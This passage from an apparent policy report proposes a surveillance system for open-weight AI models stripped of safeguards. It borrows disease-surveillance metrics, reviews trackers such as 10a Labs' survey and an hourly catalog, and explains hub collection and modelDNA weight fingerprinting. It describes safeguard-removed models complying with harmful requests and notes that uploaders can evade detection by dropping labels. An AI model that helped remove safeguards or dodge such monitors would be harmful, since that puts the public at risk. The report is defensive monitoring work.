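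South Korea's disease agency had a lower ratio, about 235 items for each event. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency needed eight trained people to reduce 99,945 items to 2,844 signals and then to 425 events from June to October 2023.

The German evaluation is the most useful for deciding how widely to search. For two weeks in July 2023, an officer screened the usual 56 sources while an evaluator screened a reference set of more than 1,000. The institute reported 20 relevant signals. The small set contained 15 of them among 1,138 articles, and the large set contained 16 among 35,546. Searching the larger set meant screening more than 34,000 additional articles to find one more signal, though the larger set also captured signals a median of half a day earlier.

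The comparison is rough because it uses only 20 signals, and the 95% confidence interval for the small set's sensitivity runs from 53% to 88%. The four signals that neither set contained came from restricted official channels, so adding more public sources would not have helped. For a hub monitor, an agreement to receive private reports from hubs and developers might similarly help more than another thousand public feeds.

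### Detection delay and lead time

Detection delay is the time from the event to the alert, and lead time is the time from the alert to the harm or deadline. A monitor can do well on one and badly on the other. Buehler and colleagues measure timeliness from when someone is exposed to a disease to when officials intervene, with milestones in between so that evaluators can see where time is lost. The following invented example applies the same idea to a copy of a model with its safeguards removed.

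| Date | What happens | Comparable milestone in an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Someone publishes the copy | Exposure |
| March 2 | The monitor collects the repository's details | The health agency receives data |
| March 3 | The automatic screen flags it | Automated alert |
| March 4 | An analyst begins a controlled test | Investigation begins |
| March 6 | The analyst confirms the case and alerts defenders | Confirmation |
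| March 9 | Defenders start urgent patching | Intervention begins |
| March 27 | An attacker first uses the copy | Further illness |

The detection delay is five days and the lead time is 21 days. If patching takes 28 days, defenders finish on April 6, ten days too late. Even a monitor that sent its alert at the moment of upload would add only five days of lead time, which still isn't enough.

These defenders need an alert about the base model instead. If an analyst had sent one on February 10, the defenders would have had 45 days before the attack. They would have needed 31, including three to get started.

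Lead time also needs careful averaging. Kim and colleagues report that South Korea's agency found eight outbreaks an average of 20 days before the World Health Organization (WHO) posted them, with a range of 5 to 41 days. But the agency first learned of another seven outbreaks from WHO's own postings. If those seven count as zero, the average lead over all 15 falls to about 11 days. These leads are also measured against WHO's postings, which may come well after people start falling ill. A hub monitor's operators could easily overstate their lead time in the same way by averaging only their successes, or by measuring their lead against news coverage instead of the first misuse.

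### A target for each step

Global health agencies have a simple standard for how quickly countries should detect and respond to outbreaks. In *7-1-7*, Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021) proposed that countries detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions within seven days of notification. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports that WHO has since adopted the target in its current program of work.

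Few outbreaks meet the full 7-1-7 target. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, examined 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Of these, 54% met the detection target, 71% the notification target and 49% the response target, but only 27% met all three. The median time to detection was six days, within the seven-day target, but the slowest event took 157 days to detect. Operators should therefore publish the share of events that met the target as well as the median, because the median can hide very long delays.

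The countries chose which events to review, so the results may not represent all outbreaks. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* later covered 134 of Liberia's 138 events between January 2024 and June 2025, and 97 of the 134 met the detection target. Severe laboratory delay was the main reason for excluding the other four, so the exclusions probably removed some of the slowest cases. A hub monitor would introduce the same bias if its operators dropped models that were too large to test promptly.

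Seven days is too slow for detection on a hub, because anyone can download the files as soon as they are public. A reasonable starting target might be one day to find a listed event, one day to notify the people who can act, and seven days to complete the first response. Hubs have an advantage over clinics because they can record when files became public, whereas epidemiologists often have to infer when an outbreak began. Analysts still need to distinguish the time of publication from the date the uploader created the repository.

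Under 7-1-7, laboratory confirmation is one of the seven early response actions that follow notification, so a country should notify the authorities while an outbreak is still only suspected. In the March example, the analyst waited for confirmation. A provisional notice on March 3 would have given defenders three more days, but notifying before confirmation would also cause some false alarms.

Speed targets cover only part of a monitor's work. In 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention and the American CDC published *An indicator framework for the monitoring and evaluation of event-based surveillance systems*, which has five levels. For a hub monitor, these could be input (the analysts employed), activity (the uploads screened), output (the alerts sent), outcome (the share of events found within a day) and impact (the vulnerabilities patched before attackers used them).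 The early levels are easy to count, but a monitor can score well on them without protecting anyone.

In practice, performance can drop at later steps in this chain. *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations* found that staff in an Ethiopian program for herding communities verified 81% of signals within 24 hours. In the largest reporting channel, however, they assessed the risk within 48 hours for only 38% of events, and the median time from report to response was nine days. At the Robert Koch Institute, only two of six officers agreed that the signals they found through EIOS led to public health action. They disagreed partly because some counted passing a signal on as "action", while others counted only what recipients did with it. The stricter meaning is better for a hub monitor because an alert protects nobody unless its recipients act on it.

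### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

Most detection systems give each item a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches real events sooner but produces more false alarms. Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, studied the problem of detecting changes in a stream of behavior. Provost's 2001 lecture slides, also titled *Activity Monitoring*, give the example of a phone customer who makes calls around New York for nine days. Then three short, fraudulent calls from Boston appear on the account within about five minutes, shortly before 2 a.m. The phone company gains most from an alarm at the first call and very little from a separate alarm at the third.

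The usual way to compare thresholds is a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. On this curve, finding an event on the first day counts the same as finding it on the thirtieth. An activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve also accounts for detection time. A published example for Temporian, a software library for time-stamped data, uses both curves to judge how well a program detects unusual behavior in 28 data-center computers.

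To draw an AMOC curve for a hub monitor, analysts replay past uploads at a fixed alert threshold. They record how many days pass before the first alert about each known event and how many false alarms occur per week. Events that the monitor misses need a penalty, such as a 30-day delay. The average delay and the false-alarm rate give one point on the curve, and repeating the replay at other thresholds gives the rest. With delay on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal, a better monitor has a curve closer to the bottom left corner.

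Costs determine which point on the curve to use. The following figures are invented and based on one real event a week and a cost of $1,000 for each false alarm.

| False alarms per week | Average delay | Weekly cost if a day's delay costs $5,000 | Weekly cost if a day's delay costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 days | $61,000 | $241,000 |
| 5 | 6 days | **$35,000** | $125,000 |
| 20 | 4 days | $40,000 | **$100,000** |
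| 70 | 3 days | $85,000 | $130,000 |

When delay does fairly little harm, the best setting produces five false alarms a week. When each day of delay does four times as much harm, it makes sense to accept 20. Removing the last day of delay isn't worthwhile in either case, because the number of false alarms rises too steeply. The best setting can also change over time as new base models increase the potential harm.

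A similar calculation shows whether a single alert is worth acting on. Let F be the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the loss that acting would prevent if it is real. Acting makes sense when the probability that the alert is real exceeds F / (F + M). Suppose M is $200,000. If acting means having an analyst review the alert for $1,000, the break-even probability is about 0.5%. A flag from the automatic screen has an 8.7% chance of being real, which easily justifies the review. If acting means emergency patching across a hospital network for $100,000, the break-even probability is 33%, which an alert reaches only if the follow-up test also flags it.

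In practice, costs are more complicated. Buehler and colleagues separate the fixed cost of running a system from the variable cost of responding to alarms, and they ask evaluators to check whether a department ever ignored a real outbreak because of repeated false alarms. The hundredth false alarm may therefore do more harm than the first. For biological threats, M is so uncertain that the formula can support almost any threshold, so giving decision-makers several settings is more honest than computing a single best one.

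A more solid estimate comes from Kentucky, where health officials in 1983 actively solicited reports of hepatitis A instead of waiting for them to arrive. According to German and colleagues, this cost $4,299, found nine additional cases and prevented an estimated seven more by treating the patients' contacts, which comes to about $614 per prevented case. Operators of a hub monitor could start by calculating their cost per additional find, which was about $478 in Kentucky, since they can count additional finds long before they can count prevented attacks.

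Changing a monitor's threshold only trades delay against false alarms. To reduce both, operators have to improve the system, for example by adding a new kind of data or a better detection method. Testing a sample of models' answers, instead of just reading the models' descriptions, might reduce both. Buehler and colleagues also acknowledge that for very rare threats the positive predictive value will stay near zero no matter what operators do. They expect part of such systems' value to come from secondary benefits, such as finding ordinary outbreaks. A hub monitor could similarly help researchers and hubs by tracing model lineages during the long periods when nothing dangerous appears.

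### Where the disease analogy fails

Uploaders, unlike viruses, can quickly change their behavior once they learn how a monitor detects them. Suppose a monitor looks for model copies with their safeguards removed, and finds 95% of those labeled "uncensored" but only 20% of those without the label. If nine in ten carry the label, the monitor's overall sensitivity is 87.5%. If uploaders notice that labeled models get removed and only half keep the label, sensitivity falls to 57.5%, even though the monitor hasn't changed. The number of alerts also falls, which an outsider could mistake for progress. Operators therefore need to remeasure sensitivity regularly and keep some detection rules private, even though secrecy makes it harder for others to check their work.

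A copied model file is as capable as the original for as long as someone stores it, whereas an outbreak can burn out as people recover, become immune or stay apart. A rapid response can therefore never end the event in the way that isolating patients can end an outbreak. Exact copying does make part of the monitor's job easier, because a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies identical copies almost perfectly. But changing even one number in the file changes the hash, so this works only against people who aren't trying to hide.

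A single upload of a sufficiently dangerous model can matter as much as a thousand, so polio surveillance is a better guide than flu surveillance. Outbreak detection usually looks for more cases than normal, but in polio surveillance, health workers investigate individual cases of sudden limp paralysis because the symptom is uncommon and serious enough for one case to justify a response.

Ordinary sensitivity also counts every event equally, however dangerous it is. If a monitor finds 99 weak models and misses one very strong one, it scores 99%. Analysts could instead weight each event by its potential harm and divide the weight of the events they found by the weight of all events. If the strong model counts for 1,000 and each weak one for 1, the score drops to 9%. These weights are a matter of judgment, but so is treating all events as equal, which is a worse choice because it ignores differences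 in harm.

The hardest difference from disease surveillance is that warnings about models are difficult to verify. A laboratory can often confirm an infection by culturing a bacterium or detecting a virus's genes, but no comparable test settles whether a model is dangerous. Analysts can measure fairly directly whether a model answers harmful requests, but its measured skill at a dangerous task depends on the questions they choose, the tools they give it and how hard they try to draw the skill out. A model that fails a test of that skill in January may pass in March with the same weights and better tools, showing that a warning analysts had dismissed as a false alarm was correct.

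Disease monitors that rely on open sources have some of the same difficulty. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues had no independent standard for which foreign outbreaks mattered to Germany, so they measured sensitivity against the 20 signals that the institute had reported. An outbreak that everyone overlooked could not count as a miss, so they accept that the true sensitivity was probably lower. Operators of a hub monitor should likewise publish the reference list and test version used for each performance figure, and recalculate old results when a better test appears.

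## What existing trackers cover and what they miss

Some groups count open models with their safeguards removed, some measure downloads, and some test how capable the leading models are. None combines all three into an early-warning monitor. The published counts of models without safeguards also vary, from about 5,000 to more than 15,000.

### How 10a Labs searched Hugging Face

The best-documented recent count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which the AI security company 10a Labs published in September 2026. The company's researchers searched Hugging Face's models and datasets for 43 "high-signal" terms, which strongly suggest that someone has removed a model's safeguards, and 12 "context-dependent" terms, which can also have innocent meanings. The list included Chinese and Japanese equivalents. The researchers also collected every repository published by 15 people or groups known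 for producing many uncensored models.

This turned up 17,727 candidate repositories. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5, to sort them into five categories. It rejected 5,367 (30.3%) as false hits, which left 12,360.

| Category | Repositories | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Original safeguard-removed models | 3,471 | 28.1% |
| Compressed repackagings | 8,164 | 66.1% |
| Merges | 547 | 4.4% |
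| Datasets associated with safeguard removal | 178 | 1.4% |

The 30.3% is the share of search results that GPT-5 threw out. It doesn't measure how often GPT-5 was wrong about the results it kept. 10a Labs ran the classifier once, did not compare its decisions with human judgments, and measured neither precision nor recall. It also reported no tests of whether the 3,471 originals answer harmful requests.

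An analyst could measure precision in about a week by checking a random 400 of the 12,360 repositories, at five minutes each. If 360 were genuine, precision would be about 90%, give or take three percentage points, so roughly 10,750 to 11,500 of all the repositories would be genuine. A second sample, from the rejected candidates, would show roughly how many real cases GPT-5 had discarded. Neither sample would include models that the search never reached, and those are probably the larger problem.

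The search found most uploaders only if they used a listed term, but it collected everything from the 15 known producers. The survey could therefore exaggerate the share of activity from a few busy accounts. For 6.3% of the repositories, the researchers also couldn't determine where the base model came from, mostly because someone had repackaged a model under an invented name without listing its parent. A monitor would need that information to judge how dangerous the model might be.

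The survey covers uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, so its data was six months old when it came out and includes no copies of GLM-5.3. It also misses repositories that disappeared before the researchers searched. Many more have disappeared since. One account with 936 repackagings, or 7.6% of the total, is no longer on Hugging Face. Repeating the search for the same months would therefore find fewer repackagings.

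For models, the survey covers only Hugging Face. 10a Labs acknowledges that it did not capture ModelScope, the Chinese code-hosting site Gitee, private repositories, direct downloads or models that people run on their own servers.

### Faster and rougher counts

One public catalog, run by a company in Estonia, is much faster. Its operators say they refresh it hourly and that it holds more than 15,000 models from more than 3,600 authors. They record when each model appeared and its file sizes and hashes. They also measure how soon altered versions follow a new base model, trace chains of derivatives up to six generations long, and note which models disappear.

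The catalog provides much of the timing data an early-warning monitor needs. Its operators aim to list every such model, but no outsider appears to have checked how complete the list is. They also don't report testing whether the models still refuse requests, so an upload with a misleading description could enter the catalog within the hour and stay there.

NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, gives a lower figure of more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. It published the figure in September, in an account of a demonstration for members of Congress, and didn't explain how it counted. At a similar NCITE event in April, lawmakers typed violent requests into models without safeguards and got detailed answers. The zero for 2023 is less surprising because it covers only one type of alteration, and Stokel-Walker traces the research behind that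 type to a 2024 paper.

The figure of more than 6,000 comes from the NPR story that WNYC carried in May. The story cites NCITE's research right after this number, but only for the finding that this type of altered model outnumbers the others on Hugging Face. It doesn't say who counted the 6,000 or how.

Academic researchers have mostly done one-off surveys. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified about 11,000 models by studying the relationships between models and datasets. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, four trained annotators read model pages by hand because the data available automatically left out too much. Such work is slow, but it could provide the checked examples that automatic trackers lack.

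### Trackers of popularity and capability

Other projects follow the whole ecosystem without looking at safeguards. *The ATOM Report* (2026) describes a program that has recorded the downloads and public details of every public Hugging Face model each day since July 2025. The site doesn't display a model's download history, so the researchers had to get figures for earlier months from Hugging Face, and these covered only six leading organizations. A monitor that starts late may never recover data on the early growth of a model that later turns out to be dangerous.

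Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* builds on this work. The newsletter's team follows data on every Hugging Face model, analyzes a few thousand language models and describes 792 of them in detail. Its dashboard updates daily and shows download and derivative counts by country and organization. An analyst could see a sudden rise in derivatives of a strong model there, but couldn't tell whether people were adapting the model to another language or removing its refusals.

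Capability trackers concentrate on the leading models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far open models trail closed ones: about three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months in October 2026. These estimates don't establish that the gap is widening, because the first two concern general ability and the last only cyber skills. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduces Concordia AI's platform, which tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 leading developers. Concordia launched a second version in July 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, and reported in August that several models had crossed a key threshold.

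Government evaluators can test more deeply because they have specialist staff and, in some cases, early access to models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open models trail closed ones in hacking skill. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart, CAISI, tries to track the thousands of copies that follow a release.

A few testers have begun to include altered models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models. Two of the models had their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. The testers asked each question once, with no follow-up, so the other models would probably do worse against a persistent user.

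### Image models and biological tools

Journalists have done much of the public tracking of harmful image models. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who offered more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. Investigations a year earlier had found hundreds of similar tools aimed at female celebrities. After Hugging Face removed some tools, Transformer found that many others remained and that most of the users it had identified still appeared to have accounts. A standing tracker could have measured how many tools came back after each removal, which occasional investigations can't do.

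Biological AI tools, which are specialized programs for tasks such as designing proteins, need a different kind of tracker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools that found only 3% had any safeguards. Of the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both.

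If a tool never had safeguards, nobody needs to remove them, so a search for "uncensored" versions would find nothing. The tool's release warrants an alert, as does an update that makes it much more capable.

### The trackers compared

The table below scores each tracker from 0 to 2 on six things a monitor for safeguard-removed models needs to do: cover several hubs and unlabeled models, refresh at least daily, count distinct sets of weights, test behavior or capability, report an event within a day, and let outsiders inspect individual entries. A 2 means the tracker meets the need fully, and a 1 means it meets it in part. The scores are judgments, and a low score often reflects that a tracker was built for a different purpose rather than built poorly.

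| Tracker | Coverage | Refresh rate | Unit counted | Validation | Detection delay | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 1: one hub, mostly labeled models | 0: one survey | 1: repositories, sorted into originals and copies | 1: one classifier, unchecked | 0: six months or more | 1: method and totals |
| Hourly catalog | 1: broad but unverified | 2: hourly | 1: models and copies, with family trees | 0: no reported tests | 2: about an hour, if it works as described | 2: every entry |
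| NCITE and press counts | 0: one to three labels | 0: occasional | 0: "models", undefined | 0: none reported | 0: totals only | 0: totals only |
| Academic surveys of altered models | 1: one hub | 0: once each | 1: repositories or models | 1: tests on small samples | 0: months | 1: methods and results |
| Interconnects | 1: one hub, all models | 2: daily | 0: downloads and derivatives | 0: no safeguard tests | 0: no alerts about altered models | 2: public dashboard and model list |
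| Epoch AI and Concordia AI | 0: leading models | 1: every few months | 2: tested models | 2: capability tests | 0: weeks to months | 1: published findings |
| AISI and CAISI | 0: selected leading models | 1: after some major releases | 2: tested models | 2: capability tests | 1: about three weeks for GLM-5.2 | 1: selected findings |
| Tech Against Terrorism pilot | 0: 27 models, two of them altered | 0: one pilot | 2: tested models | 2: graded answers | 0: no routine reporting | 1: summary results |
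| Reporting on image models | 0: accounts that journalists examined | 0: occasional | 1: adapters | 0: stated purpose only | 0: unknown | 1: findings without links |
| Survey of biological tools | 1: 375 tools | 0: one survey | 1: tools | 1: ratings of misuse potential | 0: no routine reporting | 1: summary results |

No tracker scores 2 for coverage, and none scores 2 for both validation and detection delay. The fast trackers don't test models, and the organizations that do take weeks or cover only a few models. Combining them would fill part of the gap. An analyst could take the base models that government evaluators consider dangerous, look up their altered copies in a catalog that updates hourly, and test only those copies.

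### Why the totals disagree

Sorted by date, the published totals make little sense as a series.

| Total | Date | What the counters included | What the number can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11,000 | August 2025 | Models identified through their relationships | Altered models number in the thousands even when the search doesn't rely only on labels |
| 8,608 | October 2025 | Repositories of altered models | A starting list from which to draw models for testing |
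| Some 7,000 | Late 2025 | Results for two search words | Anyone can find altered models easily |
| 12,360 | March 2026 | Repositories from 55 terms and 15 producers, including copies and datasets | A rough ratio of copies to originals on Hugging Face |
| More than 6,000 | May 2026 | Models described by one common label | Use of the label has grown about tenfold since 2024 |
| More than 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | A minimum for openly tagged models |
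| More than 5,000 | September 2026 | Models of one type, method unstated | Thousands of such models exist |
| More than 15,000 | Late 2026 | Originals and compressed copies | New uploads appear often enough to justify continuous collection |

In these figures, the number of altered models falls by half between March and May 2026 and triples after September, mostly because people counted different things. The actual number probably did not halve or triple in those periods.

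The choice of unit has the largest effect. 10a Labs could truthfully report 12,360 repositories, 12,182 without the datasets, or 3,471 original models. The highest figure is 3.6 times the lowest, whereas 15,000 is only 2.5 times 6,000. Even 3,471 may be too high for distinct models, because it is a count of repositories, and two repositories can hold the same weights.

Counts also depend on the search terms. Searching for one label misses models that uploaders describe in other words, and searching only tags misses models that have the term only in their title. A longer list of terms finds more of these models but also returns more false positives, such as a safety researcher's dataset about uncensored models. Casper did not check each result in the quick search that produced the figure of 7,000.

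The different dates of the two counts do not fully explain why their totals differ. 10a Labs saw at least 879 uploads a month in early 2026. At that pace, its count would have passed 19,000 by November. The catalog's total of more than 15,000 may therefore be too low, or it may reflect a narrower definition, a slower pace of uploads, or removals. Removals can make two accurate counts differ, because one tracker may keep deleted models in its total while another counts only those still online.

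None of the totals measures danger. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of entries involved models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on ordinary laptops and are far weaker than the leading open models. A count of distinct altered versions of each base model that evaluators consider dangerous would be more useful, but none of these trackers publishes one.

### Shared blind spots

Most counts of altered models rely on what uploaders write, so they miss models whose uploaders write nothing. Labels can also get lost without anyone intending to hide them. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) audits 2,142,823 repositories to see whether ethical restrictions carry over from a model to its derivatives. Uploaders state these restrictions voluntarily and have to restate them for each new generation, as they do with labels such as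 "uncensored". Unless every uploader repeats the label, the loss compounds with each generation. If a hypothetical 80% repeated it each time, about half of the third-generation derivatives would still carry it, and about a quarter of the sixth.

Trackers also concentrate on Hugging Face and on English. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that more than 75% of the Hugging Face models that state a language list English, but the share on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, may be quite different. Many leading open models come from China, so a Chinese hub is an obvious place for altered versions to appear. Casper and colleagues point out that people often modify and redistribute open models across several jurisdictions. A tracker that covers only one hub could record a copy as new weeks after it appeared elsewhere, making the detection delay look much shorter than it was.

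Private sharing is even harder to observe. People can pass files through closed chat groups or on a hard drive, and no hub records the transfer. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that someone could also run a powerful model without safeguards as an online service from a permissive country, open to anyone with an account. Users would need neither the weights nor an expensive computer. A count of repositories would include at most one altered model, and none if the operator never published it, however many customers the service had.

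Adapters cause a different problem because they are small and incomplete on their own. All the political deepfake tools that Transformer found were adapters for an existing image model. A tracker that covers only complete models would miss them, and one that counts adapters needs data on which base models they fit. 10a Labs had no separate category for adapters, so its totals don't show how many there are.

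Label searches and weight comparisons can both miss distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers. If the description doesn't name the model that produced the answers, the dataset of answers could be the only public trace. The 178 datasets in the 10a Labs survey therefore matter more than their 1.4% share suggests, because any number of models could be trained on one of them.

The most serious gap is between the people who count copies and the people who test capability. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 models from 8,608 repositories, about one in 430. Testing everything would be extremely expensive, since the files in the hourly catalog alone take up more than 1,000 terabytes.

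Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, shows what falls into this gap. The British and American government institutes jointly tested its hacking ability, but *Guardrails Under Test* says they used the version that its developer, Moonshot AI, ran on its own service with the safety training intact. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, 2026. The commentary says nobody outside the company could tell how the model would behave once someone removed its remaining safeguards. Attackers would want to alter the model, and the trackers that might find an altered copy had no way to measure it.

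### When a catalog becomes a directory

A public list of models without safeguards helps analysts, but the same features also help people looking for such a model, including would-be attackers. Upload times show which models are new, file sizes show which will run on a given computer, and rankings of community favorites show which ones other users found worth keeping. If a hub removes a model, a list of file hashes can help both moderators and users find the remaining copies.

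The people who run the hourly catalog present it as a research resource, arguing that comparing thousands of altered models can show what refusal training was doing. Openness also lets outsiders correct mistakes, which they can't do with an unexplained total. Listing openly labeled models probably adds little risk, since Hugging Face's own search already finds thousands of them.

This defense gets weaker as a tracker gets better. A good tracker would find models that their uploaders had not labeled, and a public list would reveal them to people who could never have found them by searching. The tracker would also test which models still work well, and publishing the scores would save attackers from having to sort the working models from those that the alteration damaged.

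Transformer's reporters faced a similar choice. They described the deepfake tools and how many they had found, withheld the names of most of the people targeted, and sent the full list of links to Hugging Face. A monitor could likewise publish its methods, error rates, typical delays and totals for each base model, and give lists of individual repositories only to hubs, evaluators and researchers who agree to protect them. Scores for specific altered models need the tightest control because they are the most useful to an attacker.

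Restricting access to the list makes the monitor harder to check. Its operators could reduce this problem by letting independent auditors draw a random sample of entries, verify them in private and publish the error rate. The public would learn more about the monitor's accuracy from that rate than from an open list that nobody has tested, but the approach requires auditors whom hubs, governments and open-model developers all trust.

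## Collecting new uploads and tracing their origins

A monitor has to find new uploads and then work out which base model each one came from. Finding new uploads is fairly easy on Hugging Face, even at its current size. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) analyzed a July 2025 snapshot of 1.86 million public models. A year later the hub held about 2.9 million, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). It gained roughly 2,850 models a day, not counting those that people uploaded and deleted in between. Tracing origins is harder, because most uploaders don't name a base model and nobody checks the names the others give.

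### Finding uploads on three hubs

A program can request a list of models from Hugging Face, newest first. According to Browserless' *Hugging Face Latest Models*, a third-party guide, each entry can include the uploader, the date of the last change, the file names and a code that identifies the repository's current version. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* shows that the list can also include each model's declared base model and number of known derivatives.

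If the program checks every five minutes, it will find about ten new models each time. That takes 288 list requests a day, plus about 2,850 to fetch the models' descriptions. Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* lists a maximum of 500 such requests every five minutes without an account, or 144,000 a day, and twice that with a free account. Hugging Face published these figures in September 2025 and still listed them in August 2026.

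Checking only the newest entries would miss some uploads. A repository created privately in January and made public in March may appear far down the list under its January date. Someone can also replace the files in an old repository. A program that fetches the whole list every night and compares it with the previous night's list would catch both, by checking for new names, missing names and changed version codes. At 50 models per request, three million models take 60,000 requests, which a free account can make in five hours.

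Hugging Face also offers notifications, which arrive faster than a nightly sweep. According to Hugging Face's *Webhooks*, a user can follow particular repositories, people or organizations and receive a message when a repository is created, deleted or moved, when its files change, or when it switches between private and public. Each subscription is limited to 1,000 messages a day. Notifications suit a list of prolific publishers, but users cannot subscribe to every derivative of a given base model. Anyone who wants notifications for the whole hub has to email the company.

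ModelScope is harder to cover. Its interface can sort models by their last change but not by creation date, so new uploads are mixed with edits to old ones. Each entry includes a creation date, so a program can separate them. A single search returns at most 3,000 results, 50 at a time. Hourly checks would therefore keep up with up to 72,000 changes a day if the changes were evenly spread. Collecting the hub's older models takes many narrower searches, such as by uploader, license or type of architecture.

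Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a public library of models to download. Its documented "list models" call covers only models already available on the user's machine. *Models from Ollama Library*, part of the documentation for the third-party tool Ollama4j, describes a workaround that reads the library's web page and extracts each model's name, download count and last update. A redesign of the page could break such a collector without any error message.

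### Searching and keeping copies

ModelScope's keyword search covers only the names of models and their authors. If an uploader mentions missing safeguards only in the description, the search won't find the model. Analysts should download every description and search their own copies, which also lets them check older uploads for terms they add later. They need terms in several languages, as 10a Labs used, along with common misspellings and slang, which change quickly.

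For each upload, the monitor should keep the description, dates, file list, declared parent and a hash of each weight file. The file hashes are needed because the hub's version code identifies the state of a repository, and two repositories with the same weights can have different codes. Ollama lists a hash for each part of a model, so an analyst can recognize identical files there without downloading them. In Ollama's newer format, each table of weights has its own hash. Matching hashes could therefore reveal a connection between two different models that share some unaltered tables in the same numerical format.

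Analysts should collect all this on the first day, since pages disappear, and take a weight fingerprint while the files are still online. A modelDNA fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes, so 1,000 a day would take up about 550 gigabytes in a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. If the hub then removes a model and someone uploads a slightly changed version under another name, analysts can still connect the two without having stored a dangerous model.

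### Watching everything or a short list

Collecting descriptions of every upload takes few resources, but examining all the models' weights and answers takes many more, so operators have to decide which models to study more closely.

A watchlist is useful because people tend to build on a small number of models. In Cebrian's data, three parent models accounted for 48.9% of the recorded fine-tuning links between vision-language models, which handle both images and text. Few models are dangerous enough to matter, which also keeps the list short. Analysts who follow ten base models closely can examine each new derivative within hours.

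A watchlist finds only what its compilers expected. It could miss a fine-tune that adds a hazardous skill to a base model nobody thought to list. The popularity of parent models also changes. Cebrian found that a few early models dominated before uploaders spread out over a wider range.

It is better to collect basic details for every upload and select only some for closer study. Analysts should examine any upload that names a listed base model, comes from a listed publisher, or has the same number of layers and table sizes as a listed model, along with a random sample of the rest. Comparing layers and table sizes requires only a few kilobytes from the start of the file, and the search tools described in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* can further filter uploads by number of weights.

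The random sample shows how much the other three rules might be missing. If analysts examine 50 unlisted uploads a day for 30 days and find no real events, they can be 95% confident that events make up less than about 0.2% of such uploads. With 2,850 arriving each day, up to five or six events a day could still be missed, so a month of sampling that finds nothing is only modest reassurance.

### Why the declared parent is not enough

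Hugging Face has an optional field for a model's base model, or parent, but doesn't verify what uploaders enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the hub's models. Cebrian found the same for about 60% of vision-language models. Some of these models have no parent because someone trained them from scratch, but few people can afford to do that with a large language model. Hugging Face once organized volunteers to fill in missing parents by hand.

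The gap was much smaller in the 10a Labs survey, which covered mostly models that people openly advertise as lacking safeguards. Uploaders have a reason to name a famous parent model if they want others to find their work, and to leave it out if they want to avoid attention. ModelScope's interface has no parent field, so analysts must look for the parent's name in the description.

Developers also dispute each other's claims about where a model came from. In July 2025 an anonymous group measured how widely the weights varied in each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. People argued about the number for days until someone pointed out that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral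 party could repeat it.

### How modelDNA compares weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's, whereas two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share a design. Bin Adil and Aamir, two independent developers, released modelDNA in July 2026 to make this comparison without downloading whole models.

Most model files begin with a header that lists each table of weights, its size and its position in the file. The program reads the header and then requests small pieces of the file. From each large table, it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 weights, or about 524,000 weights in all. A fixed rule chooses the blocks' positions from the table's function, layer and size, so the program samples the same places in any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes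 instead of about 15 gigabytes. This takes about two minutes and needs no graphics processor.

The fingerprint contains four kinds of measurement:

| Signal | What the program measures | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Spread by layer | How widely the weights vary in each layer, from the first to the last | Fine-tunes and models with further general training |
| Small vectors | Scaling factors and offsets, which are short enough to read in full | Models with heavy further training |
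| Direct similarity | How closely the sampled weights of two models match | Ordinary fine-tunes and compressed copies |
| Spectrum | The 32 largest singular values of selected tables, which describe how strongly a table stretches its inputs in its main directions | Models whose weights someone has reordered or rotated |

For direct similarity, the program treats the two sets of samples as long vectors x and y and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

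cosine = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

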